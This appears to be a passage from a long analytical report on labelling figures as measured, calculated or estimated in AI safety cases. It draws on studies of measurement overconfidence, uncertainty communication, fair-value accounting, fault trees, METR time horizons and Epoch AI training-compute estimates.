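The way researchers get access to sites may also have lowered the factors. Measuring equipment up close requires the operator's permission, and operators with clean sites are more likely to give it. Workers may fix problems when they know a measurement team is coming. Alvarez and colleagues could not determine the size of this bias.

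Readers could not have used a provenance label to decide which total to believe, because both are calculated. The 13 million tonnes is extrapolated from a sample of facilities and includes two small segments copied from EPA's inventory. The important difference was whether the underlying measurements included equipment while it was malfunctioning. The chatbot's filter test could go wrong in the same way if staff ran all 1,000 requests while the filter was working normally, but attackers also got through during outages.

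Alvarez and colleagues recommend adding the missing emissions to the inventory as an empirical correction, which would serve as a growth allowance for emission factors. Air quality managers have made such corrections before with other data.

### Measured values

Measured figures also need checking, because their stated errors can be too small. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical values of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In one set of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% were off by more than their 98% ranges allowed, when only 2% should have been. In seven smaller sets, the share of misses ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

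Henrion and Fischhoff compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge uncertain quantities. The two are similar because physicists also rely on judgment. They can calculate the random scatter in a set of readings, but they have to judge how far an undetected fault might have shifted all of them, so the range given for a measured value is partly an estimate.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and expressed the difference between them in units of their combined standard uncertainty:

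z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 10.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.3, and another reports 12.5 with 0.4, the combined uncertainty is 0.5 and z is 5. With normally distributed errors and correct uncertainties, a disagreement that large should occur about once in 1.75 million pairs. These are the shares of pairs that Bailey found beyond three thresholds:

| Type of measurement | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
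|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Researchers stated the size of their ordinary errors fairly well but were bad at allowing for the occasional enormous one. Widening every range by the same factor wouldn't fix this, because a factor large enough to cover the rare enormous errors would make most ranges far too wide.

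The causes that were identified were often mundane. At NIST, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted several measurements of radioactive half-lives. German metrologists published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and took eight years to trace the error to a plausible assumption about one component. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31.

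A laboratory's reputation is not a reliable guide to the quality of its stated ranges. Six leading national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements than usual when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, work for which they share methods and regularly compare results. Extreme disagreements were common when the same laboratories did analytical chemistry, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. AI evaluation has had much less time to establish shared methods and regular comparisons, so AI developers have little reason to expect their ranges to be better than the chemists'.

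Bailey's percentages may also be too low. Physics results published close together agree better than results published years apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations make them more alike. *Escape from Zanzibar*, a paper on precision in measurement, discusses this "bandwagon effect" in historical values for the speed of light. Several AI developers who ran the same flawed benchmark could likewise get similar results that are all wrong.

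Still, a measured value can be close to the truth even when its stated range is too narrow. A physical constant can be five standard uncertainties out and yet correct to several decimal places, whereas the mass of a new satellite part can be wrong by half. Bailey's results are a reason to repeat important measurements with different people and equipment, and to be wary of any argument that fails if a measured value falls just outside its range, but they are no reason to prefer a guess to a measurement.

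### The missing comparison group

An engineer can use data like these to check whether an allowance or a range was large enough for the figures it covered. Testing whether the labels improved forecasts would require a group of similar projects whose engineers did not use labels, and none of these studies has one.

In the spacecraft data, the mass growth figure for small new electronics on follow-on contracts is 36%, which would take a 10 kg part to 13.6 kg. With the 30% allowance, the predicted mass is 13 kg. Without the allowance, the prediction would apparently have been 10 kg, so the allowance seems to cut the error from 3.6 kg to 0.6 kg.

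But an engineer with no official allowance might have quietly written down 12 kg to be safe. A designer who knows the project has set aside 3 kg may also feel free to use it, in which case the allowance causes some of the growth it predicts. Either effect would make the real benefit smaller than it looks. The benefit could also be larger, if having to defend the label made engineers work out the original 10 kg more carefully. All of these explanations fit the final masses.

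Comparing satellites built before and after a labelling rule wouldn't show whether the rule made a difference, because design tools, suppliers and contracts changed over the same years. A convincing test would randomly assign some teams to use labels and others to work without them, then compare their figures with the finished hardware. Nobody is likely to run that experiment with satellites. Testing whether people treat the same number differently when it is marked "estimated" is much cheaper, but it doesn't show how labelling affects the engineers who produce the numbers.

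Theевidence is also biased towards figures that can be checked. Errors in estimates for a satellite come to light by the time it reaches the launch pad, and errors in physical constants come to light when physicists remeasure them. The number of people who seriously attempt a cyberattack with a chatbot next year may never be known. Judgements of that kind could be more or less accurate than the estimates in these studies, and a developer who wants to find out will have to start with questions whose answers eventually become known.

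## Whether people discount figures marked as estimates

In experiments with the public, putting the word "estimated" beside a number had almost no effect on how people responded to it. Saying plainly that the evidence was poor modestly reduced people's trust in a figure and their willingness to use it. Bank investors have paid less for assets that banks valued with unobservable inputs, though those assets were also riskier. Older, smaller studies of authors suggest that they become less overconfident when they have to consider how they could be wrong. None of this research involved AI safety cases, so applying it to them relies on analogy.

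### The word "estimated"

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the third experiment, about 1,200 people read a short news article on British unemployment. One group read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and another that it had fallen "by an estimated 116,000". Six more groups saw a range or a fuller statement of uncertainty. All six thought the number more uncertain than the first group did, by 0.37 to 0.72 standard deviations, but the group that saw only the word "estimated" did not. In the fourth experiment, which used migration figures, the wording "around 101,000" had no detectable effect either.

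In the BBC experiment, on 15 October 2019, the website randomly showed people who had come to read the news one of three versions of an article about the unemployment rate. The versions gave the rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers' average ratings of the figure's uncertainty were 3.31, 3.41 and 3.56, respectively. Only the version with the range differed reliably from the plain number, and the three groups trusted the figure about equally. The word "estimated" may have had a slight effect, since the experiment could only measure differences to within about 0.2 points, but a slight effect would be little use in a safety case.

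Ranges and sentences did better. These are the pooled results of the four online experiments, compared with giving the number alone. The unit is the standard deviation, which here reflects how much individual readers' answers varied:

| Added to the number | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

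A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in a number more than a numerical range did. In the first experiment, people who saw an unemployment figure with a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 (within 5% of the central estimate) trusted it almost as much as people who saw the figure alone. People who read only that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower" trusted it much less, perhaps because they imagined a larger error.

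In the second experiment, the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, even though some saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that without context people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. This is a problem for an executive who reads only the summary, but not for an analyst who puts the range through a formula, because a wider range widens the answer however wide it seems to the analyst.

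In these experiments, giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, even on migration, where opinions were divided. Other results are mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which readers trusted scientists more when news stories had the scientists themselves disclose more uncertainty about their work, as well as research in which disagreement between experts lowered the source's credibility. A developer may therefore lose less trust by marking its own weak figures than by leaving critics to point them out.

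A developer who marks figures only with the word "estimated" is relying on an effect that three experiments looked for and did not find. Those experiments do not show that the label is useless. Journalists use the word so often that readers may no longer notice it, and the participants were given no definition of it and saw no figures marked "measured" beside it. A safety case could supply both, and either might make the label more noticeable.

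### Statements about quality

A statement about the quality of the evidence is more explicit, and it has had clearer effects. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. According to the graphic, eye protection cut the chance of infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. In the first of two trials, people saw that the evidence was of either high or low quality. The second trial added a group who saw nothing about quality. These are its average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

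| Stated quality of evidence | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| Nothing stated | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

Labelling evidence "low" quality reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19, compared with no label. The "high" label made no reliable difference, and Schneider and colleagues concluded that people without a label responded as if the evidence were of high quality. That is slightly too strong, because the unlabelled group's average trust was about two-thirds of the way from the "low" group's to the "high" group's, and a real difference may have been too small to detect. Even so, leaving out the label makes a weak figure look better than it should.

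The effect on intentions was weaker. In the first trial, people who saw "low" were 0.18 standard deviations less inclined to wear eye protection than people who saw "high". In the second trial there was no reliable difference.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, report three studies of 6,489 people in Britain, which they ran a few months before the American trials. Participants read how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. They rated how far they trusted the figure, how likely they were to base their own behaviour on it and how far the government should rely on it. The last study compared several statements about the quality of the evidence with no statement. The effects, again in standard deviations, were:

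| Statement | Trust in the figure | Stated use in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is low | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Quality could be high or low | −0.22 (not significant) | −0.29 |
| Quality is high | +0.16 (not significant) | 0.00 |

Every group, including the one that saw no statement about quality, read that "it is estimated that" a certain number would die, so the reductions in the table are in addition to any effect of the word "estimated". In the studies, people who read that the quality was low thought the figure less certain, people who thought it less certain trusted it less, and people who trusted it less were less willing to use it. This pattern probably explains the reductions, but the analysis was exploratory, and participants only stated what they intended to do.

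Adding a reason for the low quality, such as a lack of data or disagreement between experts, made no reliable difference, so carefully explaining each label may have little effect on readers. Specialists may behave differently, since people who were better with numbers reacted more strongly to the difference between low and high quality in the first American trial.

In the British studies, labelling evidence "high quality" raised trust only slightly and never reliably increased people's willingness to use the figure. This is some reassurance that a label such as "measured" won't make readers too confident. The incentive for authors is a more serious problem. Readers treated evidence of unknown quality much like evidence of low quality, and responded more favourably to evidence with no label. An author who admits to not knowing where a number came from will therefore be trusted less than one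 who says nothing, so if labels are optional, the weakest inputs are the most likely to go unlabelled.

Participants in these experiments didn't have to decide how large an error to allow for, so the results don't show whether they discounted the figures by the right amount. Members of the public who saw a figure marked "low quality" trusted it 0.4 points less on a seven-point scale, but that drop can't be converted into a margin for error like the 30% that spacecraft engineers add when the mass of a small electronics box is marked "estimated".

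### What investors pay

Share prices do put a size on the discount, and they come from people with money at stake. The American accounting standard SFAS 157 sorts the assets that companies report at fair value, roughly the price they would fetch in an orderly sale, into three levels:

- Level 1: a quoted price for an identical asset, such as a listed share.
- Level 2: a value based on other observable inputs, such as the prices of similar bonds.
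- Level 3: a value based on unobservable inputs, such as a bank's own forecast of how many borrowers in a bundle of mortgages will default.

Level 1 corresponds roughly to "measured". The label "calculated" would often apply to both Level 2 and Level 3 values, but the levels separate them because a Level 3 calculation contains an important input that nobody can observe in a market.

Researchers infer the discount by comparing banks' share prices with the assets the banks report at each level. If investors accept reported values in full, a bank with an extra dollar of assets per share should have a share price about a dollar higher, other things being equal. If an extra dollar of Level 3 assets per share corresponded to a share price only 80 cents higher, investors would be discounting those assets by 20%.

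Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) made this comparison in *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms*, using data on banks from the first three quarters of 2008. Investors gave similar weight to Level 1 and Level 2 values and less, but still some, to Level 3. *Does Managerial Opportunism Explain the Differential Pricing* cites this study and Kolev (2008) as evidence that investors find fair values reliable enough to price. Investors' treatment of Level 3 values was closer to the spacecraft engineers' allowance than to the JORC Code's ban on counting inferred ore as reserves.

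In *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*, Goh, Li and colleagues (2015) found that investors typically priced banks' Level 3 assets lower than Level 1 and Level 2 assets from 2008 to 2011. They also found that the gap narrowed over time, which they link to markets becoming more stable after the crisis.

It is hard to know how much of the discount the label caused. An asset is usually classed as Level 3 because it rarely trades, and in 2008 many such assets were mortgage investments that hardly anyone wanted to buy. Investors who knew what a bank owned would have marked those assets down without any label. The definition of Level 3 didn't change as the gap narrowed, so the label alone can't explain the narrowing. Investors may have become less worried about the assets or learned that the banks' valuations were better than they had feared. A test that isolated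 the label's effect would put different labels on the same asset, as the experiments with readers did with the same number.

Goh and colleagues also found that investors priced even Level 1 and Level 2 assets lower at banks with less capital. A listed share has the same quoted price whichever bank owns it, so the lower pricing probably reflected worries about the bank, such as having to sell in a hurry. Part of the Level 3 discount could likewise have come from investors' opinion of the banks that held the most Level 3 assets.

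A reported value can be right even if investors discount it, because managers may know more about a rarely traded asset than the market does. In a 2013 study of mortgage servicing rights, the rights to earn fees for handling home loans, Altamuro and Zhang found that values based on managers' inputs (Level 3) reflected the assets' cash flows and risks better than values based on market inputs. Investors who discounted every Level 3 value would have undervalued those assets. AI developers also have private information about their models, and some of their estimates may be better than any measurement an outsider could make.

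Further information about an estimate may reduce the discount. *Voluntary Fair Value Disclosures Beyond SFAS 157's Three-Level Estimates* reports that investors put a higher price on Level 3 values when companies disclosed more about their reliability than the standard required. It seemed particularly important to investors whether someone external and independent had priced the asset and whether the company had put it in the right level. Companies with sound values may be more willing to disclose, so the disclosures may not have caused the higher prices.

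### Whether labels restrain authors

People often set ranges that are too narrow, and readers would have less to discount if authors corrected this themselves. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when people in a variety of experiments set ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside. The equivalent figure was 7% in the large set of particle physics measurements that Henrion and Fischhoff examined. The GUM treats a standard uncertainty based on judgement like one based on data, but these results suggest that ranges based on judgement deserve more suspicion.

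Expertise doesn't necessarily help people judge how uncertain their estimates are. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. Because the engineers were all judging the same embankment, they may have shared one mistake rather than made seven separate ones.

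Warnings reduced overconfidence a little. Slovic and colleagues had people answer questions with two possible answers and give the odds that each answer was right. One group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and how to match confidence to accuracy. That group still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions. They should have been right on at least 98% of those, but were right on 83%.

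In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested their suspicion that people become overconfident by collecting evidence for the answer they have chosen and overlooking evidence against it. In the first experiment, people listed reasons for and against both answers to a question before choosing one, and their confidence then matched their accuracy better. In the second, people chose an answer first and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it or one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

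This result counts against using a label on its own, because an author can write "estimated" beside a figure of 20 attacks a year without thinking of any reason why it might be 200. Requiring an explanation might even make matters worse if the author uses it to defend the figure. The experiment supports asking the author what would make the number wrong.

Asking people why they might be wrong may not make their confidence more accurate outside the laboratory. *Insightful or Wishful (2010)* examined lawyers' predictions about whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. Some of the lawyers first had to give reasons why they might fall short, but their confidence matched the results no better than the other lawyers' did. Unlike people answering quiz questions, lawyers have a professional stake in the success of a strategy they chose, and staff who assess their own company's model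 also have a stake in the result.

Having to justify a judgment to someone may also restrain people. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), Tetlock and Kim had people read someone's answers to part of a personality test and predict the rest. Some knew before reading that they would have to justify their predictions, some found out only after reading the answers, and others never had to justify anything. Those who knew from the start made more accurate predictions, with more appropriate confidence, than either other group.

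If an editor adds the labels to a safety case after the analysis is finished, the analysts have already formed their opinions, and having to defend them may only lead to better excuses. Analysts should know before they start that somebody will question each estimate and its label. An outside review, such as METR's of Anthropic's risk report, could have this effect on staff only if they expected it while they were still making up their minds. However, estimating the chance of a catastrophe is very different from predicting a stranger's test answers, and nobody can score the estimate soon afterwards.

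### Causes left off the page

An author can only label the inputs that an assessment includes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when something important is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The one in the study covered a car that fails to start. One group saw a full tree with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three of the main branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on their tree.

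Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have moved their share to "other". These are the results for the full tree and for one of the shortened trees:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Shortened tree (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
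| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

On the full tree, "other" and the branches missing from the shortened tree together accounted for 46.8% of failures. People who saw the shortened tree assigned only 14.0% to "other" and spread most of the difference over the causes shown. When the opposite three branches were missing, "other" should have received 61.1% but got 22.7%.

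Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did only a little better than ordinary participants given the same tree. They assigned 21.5% to "other" when it should have had 44.1%. The comparison is rough because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.

The instructions told everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and the page had a row for the rest. A standard sentence in a safety case admitting that the list of risks may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough.

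*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations. People might fail to think of unmentioned causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. In the experiment, failing to think of unmentioned causes was a broad problem, and unclear categories could add to it.

Provenance labels don't correct this and could plausibly make it worse. Suppose the chatbot's safety case correctly labels the filter's failure rate and the number of attacks, and gives an honest range for each, but leaves out the chance that someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A reviewer could check every label and find nothing wrong. The reviewer might also take the careful labelling as a sign that the choice of what to include was just as careful, although none of these experiments tested that.

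Leaving out causes can also lower people's estimate of the overall chance of failure. In a second study with the car, people who saw a shortened fault tree thought the car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. Readers of an incomplete safety case may likewise judge the whole system safer than they would if the case were complete, even if every number in it is correctly labelled.

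## Measured and estimated parts of AI capability figures

Two widely used figures for AI progress mix measured, calculated and estimated inputs. METR's 50% time horizon combines observed results from AI agents with task times that people partly measured and partly estimated. Figures for training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, usually come from a formula with at least one assumed input. Developers use capability figures like these when they judge how dangerous a model is. Both figures come with ranges, but the ranges don't cover all the ways the figures can be wrong.

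### How METR calculates a time horizon

An AI agent is a model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, making trading software run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and the time a person took is called a human baseline. If several people succeeded, the task's length is the geometric mean of their times, which is less affected by one very slow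 person than an ordinary average is.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. To turn the results into a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two cuts the odds of success by the same factor as going from four to eight. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should pass 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

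The passes and failures are measured, and the horizon is calculated from them and the task times. In the original suite, the times for 148 tasks were measured through human baselines, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21, partly from informal test runs and the lengths of similar tasks.

A few tasks don't fit any of the labels well. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which people had eight hours to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues gave each task a length of eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. That average score is measured, but the task length is a time limit that somebody chose.

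### A narrower range from fewer measured times

In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The changes for Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, were:

| | Earlier suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with human baselines | 6 (43%) | 5 (16%) |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
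| 95% range | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Upper bound divided by horizon | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The range became much narrower while the measured share of the long tasks fell by more than half. METR pointed out both facts. The measured share may even be zero. The new suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, and if those are the five long tasks with baselines, nobody observed how long any of the long tasks takes to complete.

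METR calculates the range by resampling. A computer randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, with repeats allowed at each step. It fits the curve again and repeats the process many times. The range is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. With 31 long tasks instead of 14, the result depends less on which tasks are drawn, so the narrower range reflects a real improvement. But resampling doesn't change the time listed for each task. If a researcher guessed ten hours for a task that takes five, it counts as ten hours every time it is drawn.

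If every listed time is 1.5 times too long, an agent whose true horizon is two hours gets a horizon of three. The curve depends only on the ratio t/h, so multiplying h and every t by 1.5 gives the same chances of success and an equally good fit. The same thing happens in every random draw, so both ends of the range also rise by half. The ratio of the upper bound to the horizon stays the same, so the range does not reflect this error, however many tasks METR adds.

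Errors that differ from task to task are less of a problem than systematic ones. They make some tasks look longer than they are and others shorter, which scatters the results, and the resampling picks up some of that scatter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the ranges widened by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times, however, moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

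An error of that size would lower the new horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 to 139 minutes or raise it to 736, both outside the new range. It would have moved the old horizon to 126 or 665 minutes, both well inside the old range, which was wide for reasons unrelated to this kind of error.

### How far out the task times might be

In notes on the sensitivity of its results, METR assessed the size of the errors by comparing the times of people who had done the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with baselines recorded later. About 80% of single baselines were within 3 times the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within 4 times. A single measured time is therefore only slightly more accurate than an estimate, but METR can reduce the error by timing more people. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of four baselines should be within about 1.6 times the true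 length 80% of the time.

The figure for estimates could be too favourable because METR could only check estimates for tasks that somebody later completed. Tasks that nobody attempted or finished may be harder to judge.

Kwa and colleagues found a much larger error in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had sorted software repairs by how long they thought each would take. Kwa and colleagues used 3.9 minutes as the typical time for repairs in the "under 15 minutes" category, but when they had people do four of these repairs, the geometric mean was 32.9 minutes. For one-to-four-hour repairs, the estimate of 120 minutes was close to the measured average of 131.6. The samples were tiny, and the estimated and measured times are not quite comparable, because the creators assumed an engineer who already knew the code, while the people who did the repairs were new to it.

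How long a person takes on a software task depends heavily on their familiarity with the code. On a few real repairs to METR's own software, the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Both times are measured, so a label on a human time also has to specify whose time it is.

METR counts only successful baselines, which makes the times too short if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa and colleagues had a reason to leave them out, since their pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move to tasks where they could earn more.

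METR's notes mostly point the other way. They give these effects on the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Source of uncertainty or change in method | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting for noise in task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
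| Capping task times at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower |

The published range covers only the first row, but METR found that reasonable changes to the method generally left horizons inside their ranges, and it considers the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. This is a reason not to overemphasize the labels. That reason weakens as METR adds tasks, because each addition narrows the range but does not reduce errors that the estimated times share.

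The correction for noise is needed because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those with overstated times. To estimate the size of the correction, METR added artificial noise to the task times, recorded how far the horizons moved and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, since doubling the noise sometimes left that model's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

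The logistic curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, including those it had really failed, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make it slope more gently, and a gentler curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. This problem would remain even if every input behind the 12-hour figure had been measured perfectly.

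*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

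### Effects on the trend

If the task times are all wrong by the same factor, the most famous result, how quickly horizons double, does not change. For example, if every horizon is 1.5 times too long, an increase from two hours to four appears as three to six, which is still one doubling. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days for 2019 to 2025, and ErnestScribbler's variations moved doubling times by less than 10%.

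Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The complaint about the sample is fair and is a good reason to distrust any single time horizon. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because the doubling time would be unchanged if METR's contractors were all slower than typical engineers by the same factor.

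Errors that grow or shrink with task length can distort the trend. For example, SWE-bench Verified's estimated times were far too short for easy repairs and about right for longer ones. With those estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The low estimates for easy repairs made the weaker models look worse than they were, so progress since then looked faster.

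A similar problem could affect recent results from METR's own tasks. Weak models' horizons depend on short tasks, which mostly have baselines, while strong models' horizons depend on long tasks, which mostly don't. METR has acknowledged that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Under the January 2026 suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimated times can't explain the whole change, because part of it came from lower horizons for versions of GPT-4, and those horizons are only a few minutes long. But the horizons of recent models, which depend much more on the long tasks, rose, by 55% in the case of GPT-5.

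Stronger models have made the problem worse. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so little stops the curve for a very capable model from stretching far to the right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's position as of November that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. An appendix covers baselines and the estimation of difficulty.

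METR could label each point on its chart with the share of task times near that point that were measured rather than estimated. Readers would then see that share fall as the horizons rise. An average for the whole suite would hide this decline because the short tasks have many baselines.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, in units called FLOP. Many developers don't publish it, so the research group Epoch AI works it out for a public database. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods. If the developer reports the figure, Epoch AI copies it. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations that the model's design requires. For a typical language model, the formula is

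compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. During training, each parameter takes about six operations per example (for a language model, a word or part of a word): about two when the model processes the example and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters that goes once through a trillion examples therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer has published the number of parameters and the number of examples, this calculation involves no guesses.

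The alternative is to start from the hardware. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer said that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one V100 chip for 2,500 days or of 2,500 chips for one day. The calculation is

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds a day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP a second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The inputs have different origins:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
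|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 2,500 days | Reported by the developer, as a rough figure |
| Peak speed | 125 × 10¹² FLOP a second | Manufacturer's specification, for an assumed number format |
| Utilisation | 0.3 | Estimated from similar training runs |

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. Using 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the estimate by two-thirds, to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The number format determines how precisely the chip stores each number, and chips run faster with less precise formats. The developer didn't state the format, so Epoch AI assumed one that was usual for a large company at the time. For another model, MedBERT, Epoch AI estimates that uncertainty about the format and related settings could change the answer by a factor of 4.

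Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence grades, which since June 2024 have stood for 90% ranges, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*:

- Confident: within a factor of 3. This covers figures that the developer reported directly and calculations with only small assumptions, such as the utilisation rate.
- Likely: within a factor of 10. An example is a calculation in which the number format is also in doubt.
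- Speculative: within a factor of 31. Most of the important inputs are guesses, as for GPT-4, where Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training.

If a figure of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP is graded "confident", there should be a 90% chance that the true value lies between 2.7 × 10²¹ and 2.4 × 10²². The range for a "speculative" figure runs from about a thirtieth of the figure to about thirty times it. Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for its compute, number of parameters and training data size, based on the most uncertain of the three. A reported compute figure can therefore have a poor grade because the size of the training data is unknown. This rule errs on the side of caution, unlike the pollution registers' practice of labelling a mixed total by its largest part.

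These grades rest on judgement too, so they need checking against figures that developers later publish.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers describe methods for estimating training compute from hardware or from model architecture, much like Epoch AI's. Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

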